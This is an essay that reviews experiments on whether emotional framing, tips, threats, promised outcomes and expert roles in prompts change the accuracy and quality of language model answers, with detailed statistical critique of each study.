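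The plain scores themselves are a further reason for caution. With examples and human-written prompts, a model that both papers call Llama 2 scored 5% in the EmotionPrompt experiments and 59% in the NegativePrompt experiments, on what should be the same tasks. Something in the set-up or the scoring mattered far more than anybody's feelings did. (ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored almost the same in both.)

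Other negative texts lowered scores. In the follow-up *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues added lines such as "Your friend Bob is sick" to prompts, a method they call EmotionAttack, and reported losses of about 10% in language understanding and 12% in reasoning. Another of their lines, "A girl is humming dreamily", is hardly negative. Both lines are unrelated to the task, whereas most of the NegativePrompt sentences are at least about it. The least effective NegativePrompt sentence, which is about the user's jealousy, fits this pattern. Distraction is therefore a more natural explanation of the losses than sadness, although it doesn't explain why insults should help.

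### A direct comparison of praise and threats

Joshi and colleagues designed *Sticks and Stones*, listed for the ICML conference in 2026, to settle whether it matters if the emotion is positive or negative. Two existing theories make opposite predictions. Under one, praise lowers accuracy by making a model eager to please, while under the other, threats lower it instead by acting like stress.

The study tested four hypotheses, specified in advance, in 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026 and four reasoning benchmarks. Every question appeared in each condition. Of the trials, 12,000 used positive framings, 12,000 used negative framings and 4,000 used neutral wording. The emotional framings came in three intensities.

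Positive and negative framings differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Three different analyses gave the same estimate. Any average difference between praise and threats on these questions is probably less than half a point. The studies behind the two theories had reported effects of 2 to 5 points on comparable tasks.

The comparison with neutral wording is less settled. Both kinds of emotional framing scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral, with p-values of about 0.02 before Holm's correction for multiple tests and about 0.06 after it, just over the usual threshold. An uncorrected p-value of 0.02 for a gap of that size implies a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, which is also what the textbook formula gives for 4,000 neutral and 12,000 emotional trials treated as independent. So this comparison apparently didn't benefit from the paired design,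 and a paired analysis might well have settled the question either way. Even so, the implied interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a loss of about 0.2, so an average gain is unlikely.

After seeing the main result, Joshi and colleagues added a control with a distracting sentence that wasn't emotional. They say the outcome supports the view that any irrelevant text slightly lowers accuracy. That is plausible, and it would also fit Bob and the humming girl. But they already knew what they were trying to explain when they added the control, so it deserves less weight than the planned tests.

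They also criticize the original EmotionPrompt claim, saying its estimates came from 13 to 20 items. This criticism seems overstated, because the EmotionPrompt paper lists 100 questions for most tasks and 15 to 25 for only a few. Selecting the best phrase is a more serious problem than the number of questions.

The models answered 88.9% of the 4,000 neutral trials correctly and made about 440 errors. A framing that corrected one error in ten would add 1.1 percentage points, so the high baseline still left room for a useful gain. But some of those errors may come from faulty questions or gaps in the model's knowledge, which extra checking would not fix. The pooled results could also hide a mild sentence that helps and an extreme one that hurts, or two models that respond in opposite ways. The experiment tested praise and threats, so a sober statement of what depends on the answer might have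 a different effect.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, did test the career sentence on harder material. They used 198 science questions, which people with PhDs in the field answer correctly about 65% of the time, and 100 engineering questions. Five models answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts, one of which added "This is very important to my career!" On the science questions, only five of the 40 comparisons between a baseline and a variation were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

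One of the five significant results was for the career sentence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a difference of 4 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.5). This was a gain if the scores were subtracted in the order the two prompts are named. Four of the five results came from this model, which may be due to an unlucky baseline. All the model's variations share one baseline, so a chance error in it would make several of them look different at once. Until somebody repeats the run, 4 points on one model out of five is weak evidence for a sentence that people recommend for every model.

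### Six emotions on six benchmarks

A statement of stakes often also expresses worry. Zhao and colleagues, based mainly at Harvard, studied the effect of emotion by itself. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question. GPT-4o wrote these sentences, and some are quite raw, such as "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" The main experiment tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks, which ranged from school mathematics and medical exam questions to reading comprehension and social reasoning.

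Accuracy hardly changed in most combinations of model and task. The fearful sentences come closest to stating stakes; one reads "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here." On the mathematics problems, where the researchers also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS, the fearful sentences changed the four models' accuracy by +0.1, −1.3, −0.3 and +0.1 points.

Stronger wording made little difference either. On the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and varied the other emotions the same way. As the wording grew stronger, some models lost a little accuracy and others stayed flat or recovered, but none collapsed. To test whether machine-written emotion was unconvincing, four graduate students wrote their own sentences for 250 medical questions, of which 219 could be scored. Qwen3-14B did about equally well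 with the human-written and machine-written sentences. But with so few questions, the comparison would probably miss a difference of 3 or 4 points.

Social reasoning was the exception. On SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, results varied more between models and emotions, and no emotion was consistently best. Zhao and colleagues think emotional context interacts with questions that are already about feelings. For example, a model could take "I feel like crying over this mess" as a fact about someone in the story. Another possibility is that models are nearly undecided on more of the social questions, so any change of wording would change more answers. In that case, a neutral sentence would have produced the same spread.

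### Choosing an emotion for each question

EmotionRL, the network that Zhao and colleagues trained to pick an emotional sentence for each question, works as follows:

1. A separate, fixed language model turns each training question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The model under test answers the question six times, once after each emotional sentence. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
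3. A formula turns the six rewards into target weights that add up to 1.
4. A small neural network learns to predict these weights from the list of numbers.
5. For a new question, the network picks the emotion to which it gives the highest weight, and the model under test answers once.

With the settings they used, the target weight for emotion k is

w(k) = exp(r(k)) / [exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(6))],

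where r is the reward. (They first subtract the average reward from each one, but this cancels out.) If only fear led to a right answer, fear gets a weight of 2.72 / 7.72 ≈ 0.35 and each other emotion gets 0.13. If all six answers were right, or all six wrong, every emotion gets one sixth and the network learns nothing about which to prefer. On a benchmark where the model is right 94% of the time, most questions will be of this uninformative kind.

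On unseen questions from five benchmarks, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. The network selects an emotion without access to the answers, so noise in the results gives it no expected gain over that average. A real gain would mean that the network had learned some pattern, perhaps only that one emotion works slightly better across a whole benchmark. The published chart has no error bars, so the gains could also be sampling error.

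Beating the average emotion is also of limited use where the fixed sentences lowered accuracy, as they did on several benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues present the removal of this loss as one of EmotionRL's main achievements, but a user can remove it by leaving the sentence out. EmotionRL can't, because it must always pick one of the six emotions. Adding "no sentence" as a seventh choice would show how often the network still selects an emotion when it doesn't have to.

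### Tone and open answers

Every question in these benchmarks has a right answer, whereas the human ratings in the EmotionPrompt paper were of open-ended writing. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, listed for NeurIPS 2025, compares neutral, supportive and threatening prompts on open-ended answers. The prompts contained equivalent facts, and the researchers graded the answers for accuracy, relevance, coherence, depth, language, creativity and how well they followed instructions. Neutral prompts were generally the most reliable. Quality varied more with supportive prompts and most with threatening ones, and the effects differed between models.

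Greater variability could matter to someone who sends a request only once, even if average quality stays the same. But the published summary gives no numbers for the differences, so a reader can't compare them with ordinary variation between runs.

Encouragement may also change what a model says about the user's own work. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure remarks to requests for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by about 2% at most, and they ran no significance tests. They also had the model give feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without a remark, and then asked it which feedback was more positive. When the model itself had written the encouraging remarks, it chose the feedback given after the remark in 61% to 73% of comparisons. When people had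 written them, it did so in only 39% to 53%, so the paper's claim that positive emotion generally makes the model more agreeable is too broad. Where the effect does occur, users may misjudge a framing if they go by how much the reply pleases them, because a warmer review of a bad proof is a worse review even if they like it more.

### Did older models respond more?

A defender of emotional prompts can reply that the gains in the original experiments were real but have since disappeared, because those experiments used models from 2023 and today's models already work as carefully as they can.

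The old data only partly support the idea that weaker models had more to gain. Without worked examples, the average emotional phrase lowered the Instruction Induction score of Flan-T5-Large, the smallest and weakest of the six models, from 25.3% to 22.9%. BLOOM, a much larger model from the same period, lost nearly 4 points, while Vicuna and Llama 2 gained 5.7 and 2.5 points. Li and colleagues suggested that larger models may benefit more, and attributed GPT-4's small gain to its high starting score. But they ranked the models by the gain from the best phrase, so their ranking has the same flaw as the headline figures.

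Vaugrante and colleagues came closer to a direct test in June 2024. They tested six models, including the small Llama 3-8B and GPT-3.5, which produced the "ChatGPT" results in the original paper. On 750 questions they had checked by hand, emotional phrases raised accuracy by about 1% (p = 0.74). They found no significant gain for any model on any benchmark, though a test of one model on 150 questions would detect only large effects. Every model also had to put a marker before its final answer. If the phrases had helped older models mainly by getting them to answer in a form the scoring program recognised, the marker would have removed that benefit.

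Small models may still react to emotional wording in other ways. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, reports that small models running on local machines behaved measurably differently after emotionally framed follow-up messages. Their behaviour could change while their accuracy stays the same or falls.

The old gains and the new null results conflict less than their headlines do. Most of the original gain on human-written prompts without examples disappears when the best phrase's score is no longer used to represent all the phrases, leaving less than half a point on either set of tasks. The more consistent gains with worked examples could be real, and could also be specific to those models and that prompt layout. The weights of Flan-T5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and BLOOM are public, so anyone could repeat those runs with a neutral sentence as a control. For current models, the best estimate is that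 an emotional sentence in front of a question with a definite answer does nothing useful on average and may lower the score by about a point. None of these experiments asked a model to repair a program, as the developer with the billing bug would, or counted the checks the model made along the way.

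## Rewards compared with plain requests to try harder

A request to try harder asks for better work directly, and developers train models to do what prompts ask. An offer of a tip only gives the model a reason to do better work. For the offer to have an effect, the model has to treat the promise as real, change its behaviour for money, and connect the reward with more thorough work. Many popular prompts combine the two, as in "I'll tip you $200 if you check every code path."

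### Tips

The habit of offering tips dates from late 2023. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* describes an informal test by thebes, a programmer on X, who asked ChatGPT for code and pretended she would pay for a good answer. Her result, which went viral, was that the replies got longer. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported a best-case gain of 45% from a study of 26 prompting strategies.

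In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) ran a more careful test inspired by the same post on X. They gave four models 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or judging grammar, and collected 11,000 answers from each model for each version of the prompt. The tipping versions ended with a sentence like "I'm going to tip $10 for a perfect response!" The table gives accuracy over all the tasks.

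| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

ChatGPT did about equally well whatever the offer, and slightly better with no mention of money. The smallest Llama model gained about 10 points when offered a small tip, which is far too much to be chance with 11,000 answers. But it also gained nearly 8 points when the researchers rephrased the question as a command, so wording unrelated to payment affected it too. The researchers also requested "a perfect response" when they offered a tip, but not when they refused one.

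Comparing tips of different sizes is the best way to isolate the effect of the money, because only the amount changes. In all three Llama models, accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower with a $1,000 tip than with a $1 tip.

These are old models, but results from newer ones give little reason to revive the practice. Meincke and colleagues tested nine prompts in 2025, some of which offered payment, and few of their comparisons on science questions were significant.

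*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Mistral 7B, a small open model, rated itself as more motivated when given an offer of money, encouragement or an appeal to guilt, but none clearly improved its performance. With no added text, the model rated its motivation before a task at 81.0. The rating rose to 85.0 with money, 88.1 with encouragement and 89.8 with guilt. Its performance score was 5.105 with no added text, 5.099 with encouragement and 5.108 with guilt. With money, the score fell to 5.010, a small but significant drop, and the answers were about 12 tokens shorter.

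### Promises chosen to suit each model

Perhaps tips fail because a language model has no use for money. Zhou and Ackerman designed their study around a better candidate for a reward, promising each model an outcome that the same model had already chosen over others. The procedure had five steps:

1. They repeatedly showed each of seven models two outcomes and asked it to choose. The outcomes involved saving people of a given religion or nationality, saving animals, or enacting a policy. Each pair appeared in both orders.
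2. From these choices they calculated a number for each outcome, called its utility. A higher utility means that the model chooses the outcome more readily.
3. They checked the utilities against choices they had held back. The utilities predicted 94.4% of these correctly on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.
4. They took one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third, and put them into two otherwise identical writing prompts.
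5. The model responded to both prompts, and the judges compared the two texts without seeing the promises.

The second step uses a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the appeal of an outcome as varying from one choice to the next around a fixed average, the utility u, with a spread σ. In its usual form, the probability that a model chooses outcome i over outcome j is

P(i over j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²)),

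where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both spreads are 1, a utility gap of 1 means that the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. The average gap between the paired promises was 2.18, which would correspond to about 94%.

The rankings were mostly sensible. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving 60 humans had a utility of 3.23 and saving one jellyfish had a utility of −2.17. But models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, which was presumably unintended. This ranking would matter much more if models also worked harder for the people they ranked higher.

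One prompt asked for a competition essay on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. The other tasks were grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. There were 8,400 pairs to judge, 75 for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four types of outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman then ran other comparisons with the same kinds of task, judged the same way. The win rates below are for the condition named first and exclude ties.

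| Comparison | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital project | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |
| Effort instruction against none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
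| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but these tests could easily have missed a modest effect in one model. Each combination had 300 pairs, of which only about 138 on average had a winner. After the correction for 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 63% for the difference to count as reliable.

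The pooled result is stronger evidence. Judges declared a tie in 54% of the pairs, so even a win rate of 53.6%, the top of the interval, would mean that the text written for the preferred outcome won about 25% of all pairs and lost 21%. (The paper describes a majority vote among the judges, whereas *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the post that announced the study, describes the results as covering only unanimous verdicts. A unanimity rule would help explain the many ties.)

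The win rate didn't clearly rise as differences in utility grew, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. On LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of the programming problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

### What the effort instruction changed

The effort instruction called the text extremely important and told the model to use "the maximum care and effort available" and not to write a "merely adequate" text. It produced a significant gain in 25 of the 28 combinations, and all three exceptions were translations. The reward can't explain the gain, because both versions of the prompt promised the same funding for a children's hospital.

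However, the choice of tasks favoured this result. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers first tried the strongest system prompt they could think of, which combined a world-class role, a prestigious award, the model's professional reputation and a demand for its best effort. It didn't improve scores on LiveCodeBench, hard science questions or problems from a mathematics contest. They then looked for tasks where such a prompt did help, and found that it helped with writing. This was a sensible way to test incentives, because a reward can't have an effect on tasks where no prompt improves the work. But it means the 76.8% describes tasks where urging the model to try harder was already known to help. A developer's billing bug is probably more like the programming problems, where the prompt didn't help.

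The effort instruction added 66 words to incident reports, about 17 to essays and 14 to grant abstracts, so some of the wins may reflect the judges' preference for length.

Multiplying two published figures gives a rough estimate of how much length contributed to the gain. In incident reports, the instruction increased length by 0.58 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra length went with a rise of 0.26 in the panel's score, for a product of 0.15. If a loss scores 0 and a win scores 1, a win rate of 80.7% is 0.31 above an even split, so length would account for about half of the gain. If a loss scores −1 instead, the gain doubles and length would account for a quarter. On these two scales, the estimated shares are 27% and 14% for essays, and 16% and 8% for grant abstracts. These estimates ignore ties and attribute to length any benefit from useful content in the extra words.

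Length matters, but it probably doesn't explain most of the effect outside incident reports. Zhou and Ackerman had another model compare up to 120 pairs of texts per task on specific qualities, and adjusted the results for word count. Arguments in essays were still 0.39 standard deviations deeper, and the essays ended more coherently. Incident reports described the impact more specifically and said more about how to detect such a failure. Grant abstracts improved by 0.68 standard deviations on a combined measure, the largest of these gains.

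The comparison also covered qualities that bear on whether the model took more care, namely the precision of the timeline and root cause in incident reports, and the accuracy of names, numbers and terminology in translations. None met the paper's criteria for a clear improvement that the judges also rewarded, though the translations did improve in fluency and structure. With 120 pairs, the test could have missed moderate gains in accuracy, and the translations may already have had the names and numbers right. Still, the evidence is stronger for fuller and better-written work than for more checking.

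### Whether the model has to believe the promise

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found in paired choices do not act as incentives. A reader objected in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that a model can probably tell that the scenario is fake. A person who cares about pandas also won't write a better essay to help them if she doubts that the sponsor exists.

The reply in the comments was that harmful outcomes did change the work when placed in the same position in the same kind of prompt. When winning would fund something like bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, some models refused to write. After the researchers excluded refusals, the remaining texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from prompts that named no sponsor or outcome. They were 15 to 25 words shorter in the three tasks other than translation. Grant abstracts declined most in quality, and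 were weaker on risk, evaluation and measurable impact even after the researchers adjusted for length.

This shows that the sentence about the outcome affected the models' writing, but not that the models believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, but models have no comparable training about pandas. The bioweapons training could weaken a response whether or not the sponsor is real, so a poor grant abstract might be a partial refusal.

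The reply also cites the models' written reasoning, which other models judged to show belief much more often than suspicion. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't cover the main results, which come from runs with reasoning turned off. A better test might run many rounds in which the model sees earlier promises kept, or look for signs of disbelief in its internal activity.

If disbelief is the explanation, models might still have preferences that could motivate them under more convincing conditions. That possibility would make little difference to a user who types an offer of $200, since her promise is no more credible than the sponsor's.

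The data on preferences also contain one exception. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest gap in utility, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this to policy outcomes, where models seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked very low. Their texts for preferred policies were no better than those written with no stated outcome. If that explanation is right, a bad enough outcome can lower the quality of a model's writing.

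### Preferences and the help a model gives

A model could also act on its preferences by choosing whom to help or what to recommend, without changing the quality of its work. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this on five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They had each model compare 72 possible donation recipients by which had the most positive impact on the world, then checked whether the resulting ranking predicted the model's behaviour in separate conversations.

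Each model's ranking of which recipients do the most good almost perfectly predicted its advice to a user who had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The correlation between that ranking and the one based on its advice was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. A weaker result would have been surprising, because who does the most good and who should get a donation are nearly the same question. All five models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

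To test the quality of work, Slama and colleagues asked models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win a prize for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient high, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The strongest correlation was 0.64, but that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 60 answers. The correlation can look strong despite this small effect because averaging over thousands of questions makes even tiny differences easy to rank.

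Even that difference may not come from the preference. Some recipients' names could be more distracting than others, and the researchers say their correlations don't establish a cause.

Tests on two sets of harder tasks that required tools showed no significant effect, but they were much too small to rule out a small one. Each model attempted 53 general tasks and 16 security challenges, 25 times each for preferred recipients and 25 times for dispreferred ones. If the runs were independent and accuracy was near 50%, the tests could reliably detect differences of about 5 points on the general tasks and 10 on the security challenges, but had no realistic chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points.

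In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models consistently favoured some kinds of work over others, such as technical jobs over real estate, and more capable models had stronger preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* therefore goes too far in suggesting that undesirable preferences are likely not a safety concern. A model that doesn't write better essays for its favourite country can still give biased advice about where to send money.

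### A threatened job, tested again

One blogger's experience shows how people can credit a reward or threat with an improvement that came from an instruction. The blogger, who writes at zonted.pages.dev, told Claude that a job depended on an audit, and reported that the result scored 24% higher than the one from a polite request, based on a single run of each prompt.

The retest used four prompts: the plain task, a promised promotion, a threatened job loss, and a family that would go hungry. Claude Opus 4.8 did three tasks under each prompt: finding the bugs in a browser game, building a typing game, and explaining a website's loss of traffic. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the work without being told which prompt had produced it. This time the job threat scored lowest on bug-finding, with 20 points to the plain prompt's 24. The hunger prompt scored highest on bug-finding and the traffic analysis.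 The promotion prompt scored highest on building the game, although it promised a raise for finding "all the defects".

The blogger emphasizes that the plain prompt never came first. With four equally good prompts and three tasks, any given prompt has a 42% chance of never coming first (0.75³), so this is very weak evidence. Each combination was also run only once.

The result for the typing game is more suggestive. The plain prompt scored 12 and the others scored 18 to 23. The plain version did what the short specification asked, but got no points for working on phones, accessibility or saving data, which the grading rewarded even though the specification hadn't asked for them. The other prompts all added some request for quality, such as doing the work "thoroughly", which a model could have taken as a sign that the optional features counted.

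The blogger concludes from this that telling the model to treat optional features as mandatory gives the "same lift" as the threat. That is plausible, but none of the twelve sessions tested it. The instruction would also change the task, because a model that then skipped phone support would have failed to do what the user asked. That is an advantage for someone who wants a better result. The developer with the billing bug could ask for tests that cover months of 28, 29, 30 and 31 days, without mentioning her job, and then check whether the model had written them.

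## Roles given to the model and facts given about the user

A developer who asks for particular tests tells the model exactly what to do, whereas a role prompt leaves the model to work that out from a job title. "You are a senior payments engineer" can set a style, so that the reply reads like a note from one engineer to another. It can also narrow the subject to billing periods rather than the layout of the invoice, and imply a standard of competence, because people expect a senior engineer to get the repair right.

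A role prompt can set a style, hint at the subject and imply a standard of work, but only the implied standard has to do with care. A new style can change the reply without changing the work behind it, and a hint about the subject may help the model find a bug sooner without making it check anything. Most role prompts do all three at once, so if the model does better after "You are a senior payments engineer", we can't tell which one helped.

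### Expert roles on questions with one right answer

In their study of personas, Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements for how a role should affect accuracy:

- An expert role that matches the task should not lower it.
- An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should not change it.
- A relevant attribute, such as level of education, should change it in the expected direction.

The study tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. The 21,575 questions covered mathematics, professional subjects, logic puzzles and common misconceptions.

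Expert roles mostly met the requirement. Accuracy rose or did not change significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama 3.1-70B did best with roles written for each question, which never lowered its accuracy significantly and, at one level of specialization, raised it in 37% of tasks. But Gemma 2-27B did significantly worse with the narrowest roles in 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved in.

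Counting "no significant change" as a success is lenient for the smaller tasks. Suppose a role changes 20 of a model's answers to the 200 logic grid puzzles, 14 from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, but the drop is not significant (p is about 0.12), so the role counts as a success.

Roles that stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology", produced no significant gain on average. A separate model wrote the other roles, producing three for each question in order of increasing specialization. In one example it was given, a question about the size of a pizza, the roles went from "an expert in math" to an expert in geometry to "an expert in computing the area of a circle". The two more specialized levels raised accuracy significantly, and each extra level added 0.8 points on average.

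The narrow roles may improve answers by holding the model to a higher standard of expertise, but they also contain hints. The pizza role indicates which formula to use. Another role, written for questions where a passage contradicts known facts, describes an expert who uses the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which effectively tells the model how to answer. Until someone runs a matched control that names the topic without the expert, as in "This problem is about the area of a circle", the gains are at least as likely to come from the hints as from added care.

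The test of education used six roles, from "uneducated" to graduate level. For each task, the researchers compared the expected ranking of the roles with the actual one, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Six roles make 15 pairs, so 12 pairs in the expected order and 3 reversed would give (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern. Across all models, each extra level of education was associated with a rise of 0.7 points. That slope alone doesn't show whether an educated role raises accuracy or an uneducated one lowers it.

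### A name and a favourite colour

Suppose a model solves 300 of the 479 geometry problems when it gets no role. The tester then adds "Your name is Gustavo" to the prompt, and the model solves 290 of the same problems. Its accuracy has fallen by 10 / 479, or 2.1 percentage points. The tester repeats this with eleven other names, from Alexander to Yumi. If none of them lowers accuracy more than Gustavo, the model's robustness score for this task is −2.1. A model that ignored names would score 0.

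In the experiments, the worst-performing persona name or colour significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered it. Using only the worst result exaggerates the harm, but a regression comparing types of persona with the plain prompt also found a significant drop for names and colours. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The largest drops, of almost 30 points, seem too large to reflect a loss of mathematical or factual ability. The researchers used fixed text patterns to extract the answers, so the added sentence may have lowered scores by changing how some models formatted their replies.

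Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to keep irrelevant persona details from affecting the model's answers. The first added rules to the prompt, including one that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. The third combined the two. Across the nine models as a whole, these remedies made the results worse, but in the two largest, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B, they reduced the effect of irrelevant details and kept the benefit of expert roles.

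If an irrelevant sentence about the model's identity tends to lower accuracy, an expert role that leaves accuracy unchanged may be offsetting a small drop. Comparing "You are an expert in geometry" with "Your name is Gustavo" would therefore measure the value of the expertise more fairly than comparing it with no role at all.

### A split between kinds of task

Studies of expert roles have produced conflicting results. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, from huge amounts of text, and learn to follow requests, adopt a tone or refuse in later training. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that an expert role strengthens what the later training taught but interferes with recall of facts, which would explain the conflict.

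The paper's main evidence comes from three kinds of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role and 66.3% with a long one. On a set of attempts to get round a model's safety training, a long "Safety Monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10, reported scores rose in writing, role-play, reasoning, STEM subjects and extracting information, but fell in mathematics, coding and the humanities.

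The full results are less consistent. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much each model's score changes when the prompt contains the matching role.

| Test | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
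| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy (points) | −2.7 | −22.1 | −1.4 |
| Refusals on safety tests (points) | +7.0 | +9.1 | +1.9 |

All three models lose points in mathematics, coding, humanities and MMLU, and all three refuse more often. Only one gains in writing, by a tenth of a point. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, and the published margins for Qwen are often around half a point, so many of Qwen's changes could be noise.

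With a role in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the social science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Worse recall would not normally push accuracy below chance, so Llama's drop on MMLU probably isn't a failure to remember facts. The role may have stopped it from giving a usable answer. The choice of role mattered little. Average MMLU accuracy was 49.1% over all twelve roles, matching or not, and 46.3% over the matching experts alone, so most of the harm seems to come from having any role in the prompt.

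The explanation based on stages of training is also a little too flexible. Hu and colleagues count logical reasoning among the abilities that roles can damage, but when reasoning scores rose, they attributed the gain to better formatting. They didn't measure anything inside the models that could separate the two effects. Most of the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

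Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, a system that learns when to imitate answers written under a role. During training, the model compares its answers with and without the role twice, swapping their order, and keeps the answer written under the role only if it wins both times. On Qwen, this raised the overall score from 71.8 to 73.5 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, whereas always using the matching expert role gave 72.2.

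### Deeper answers that are harder to read

A single quality score can hide changes that cancel out. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, therefore scored six qualities separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, each in four ways:

1. It got no role.
2. It got a generic role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist."
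3. A search program picked, from 38 detailed role prompts, the one closest in meaning to the question.
4. The same search produced a shortlist, from which another model, Gemini Flash, chose the role.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Closest role | Role from shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
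| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the detailed roles made answers deeper and less clear. Accuracy was about the same with the generic expert role and slightly lower with the detailed roles. A judge model assigned these accuracy scores, so they are weaker evidence than checks against known answers.

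The prompts explain part of the trade-off between depth and clarity. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so following them would be expected to make answers less clear. The generic role, which presumably encouraged this less, changed both scores less. Answers with the detailed roles were also longer, with more caveats and structured recommendations, all of which a judge may mistake for depth.

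Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. When users asked for advice, such as what to do about chest pain on the stairs, answers given with the shortlisted role scored slightly higher than those without a role (4.40 against 4.38). Having no role worked better for explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.44 against 4.32). The questions were invented and only one model answered them, so the figures indicate where roles might help, not how much.

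### "World-class" against "skilled"

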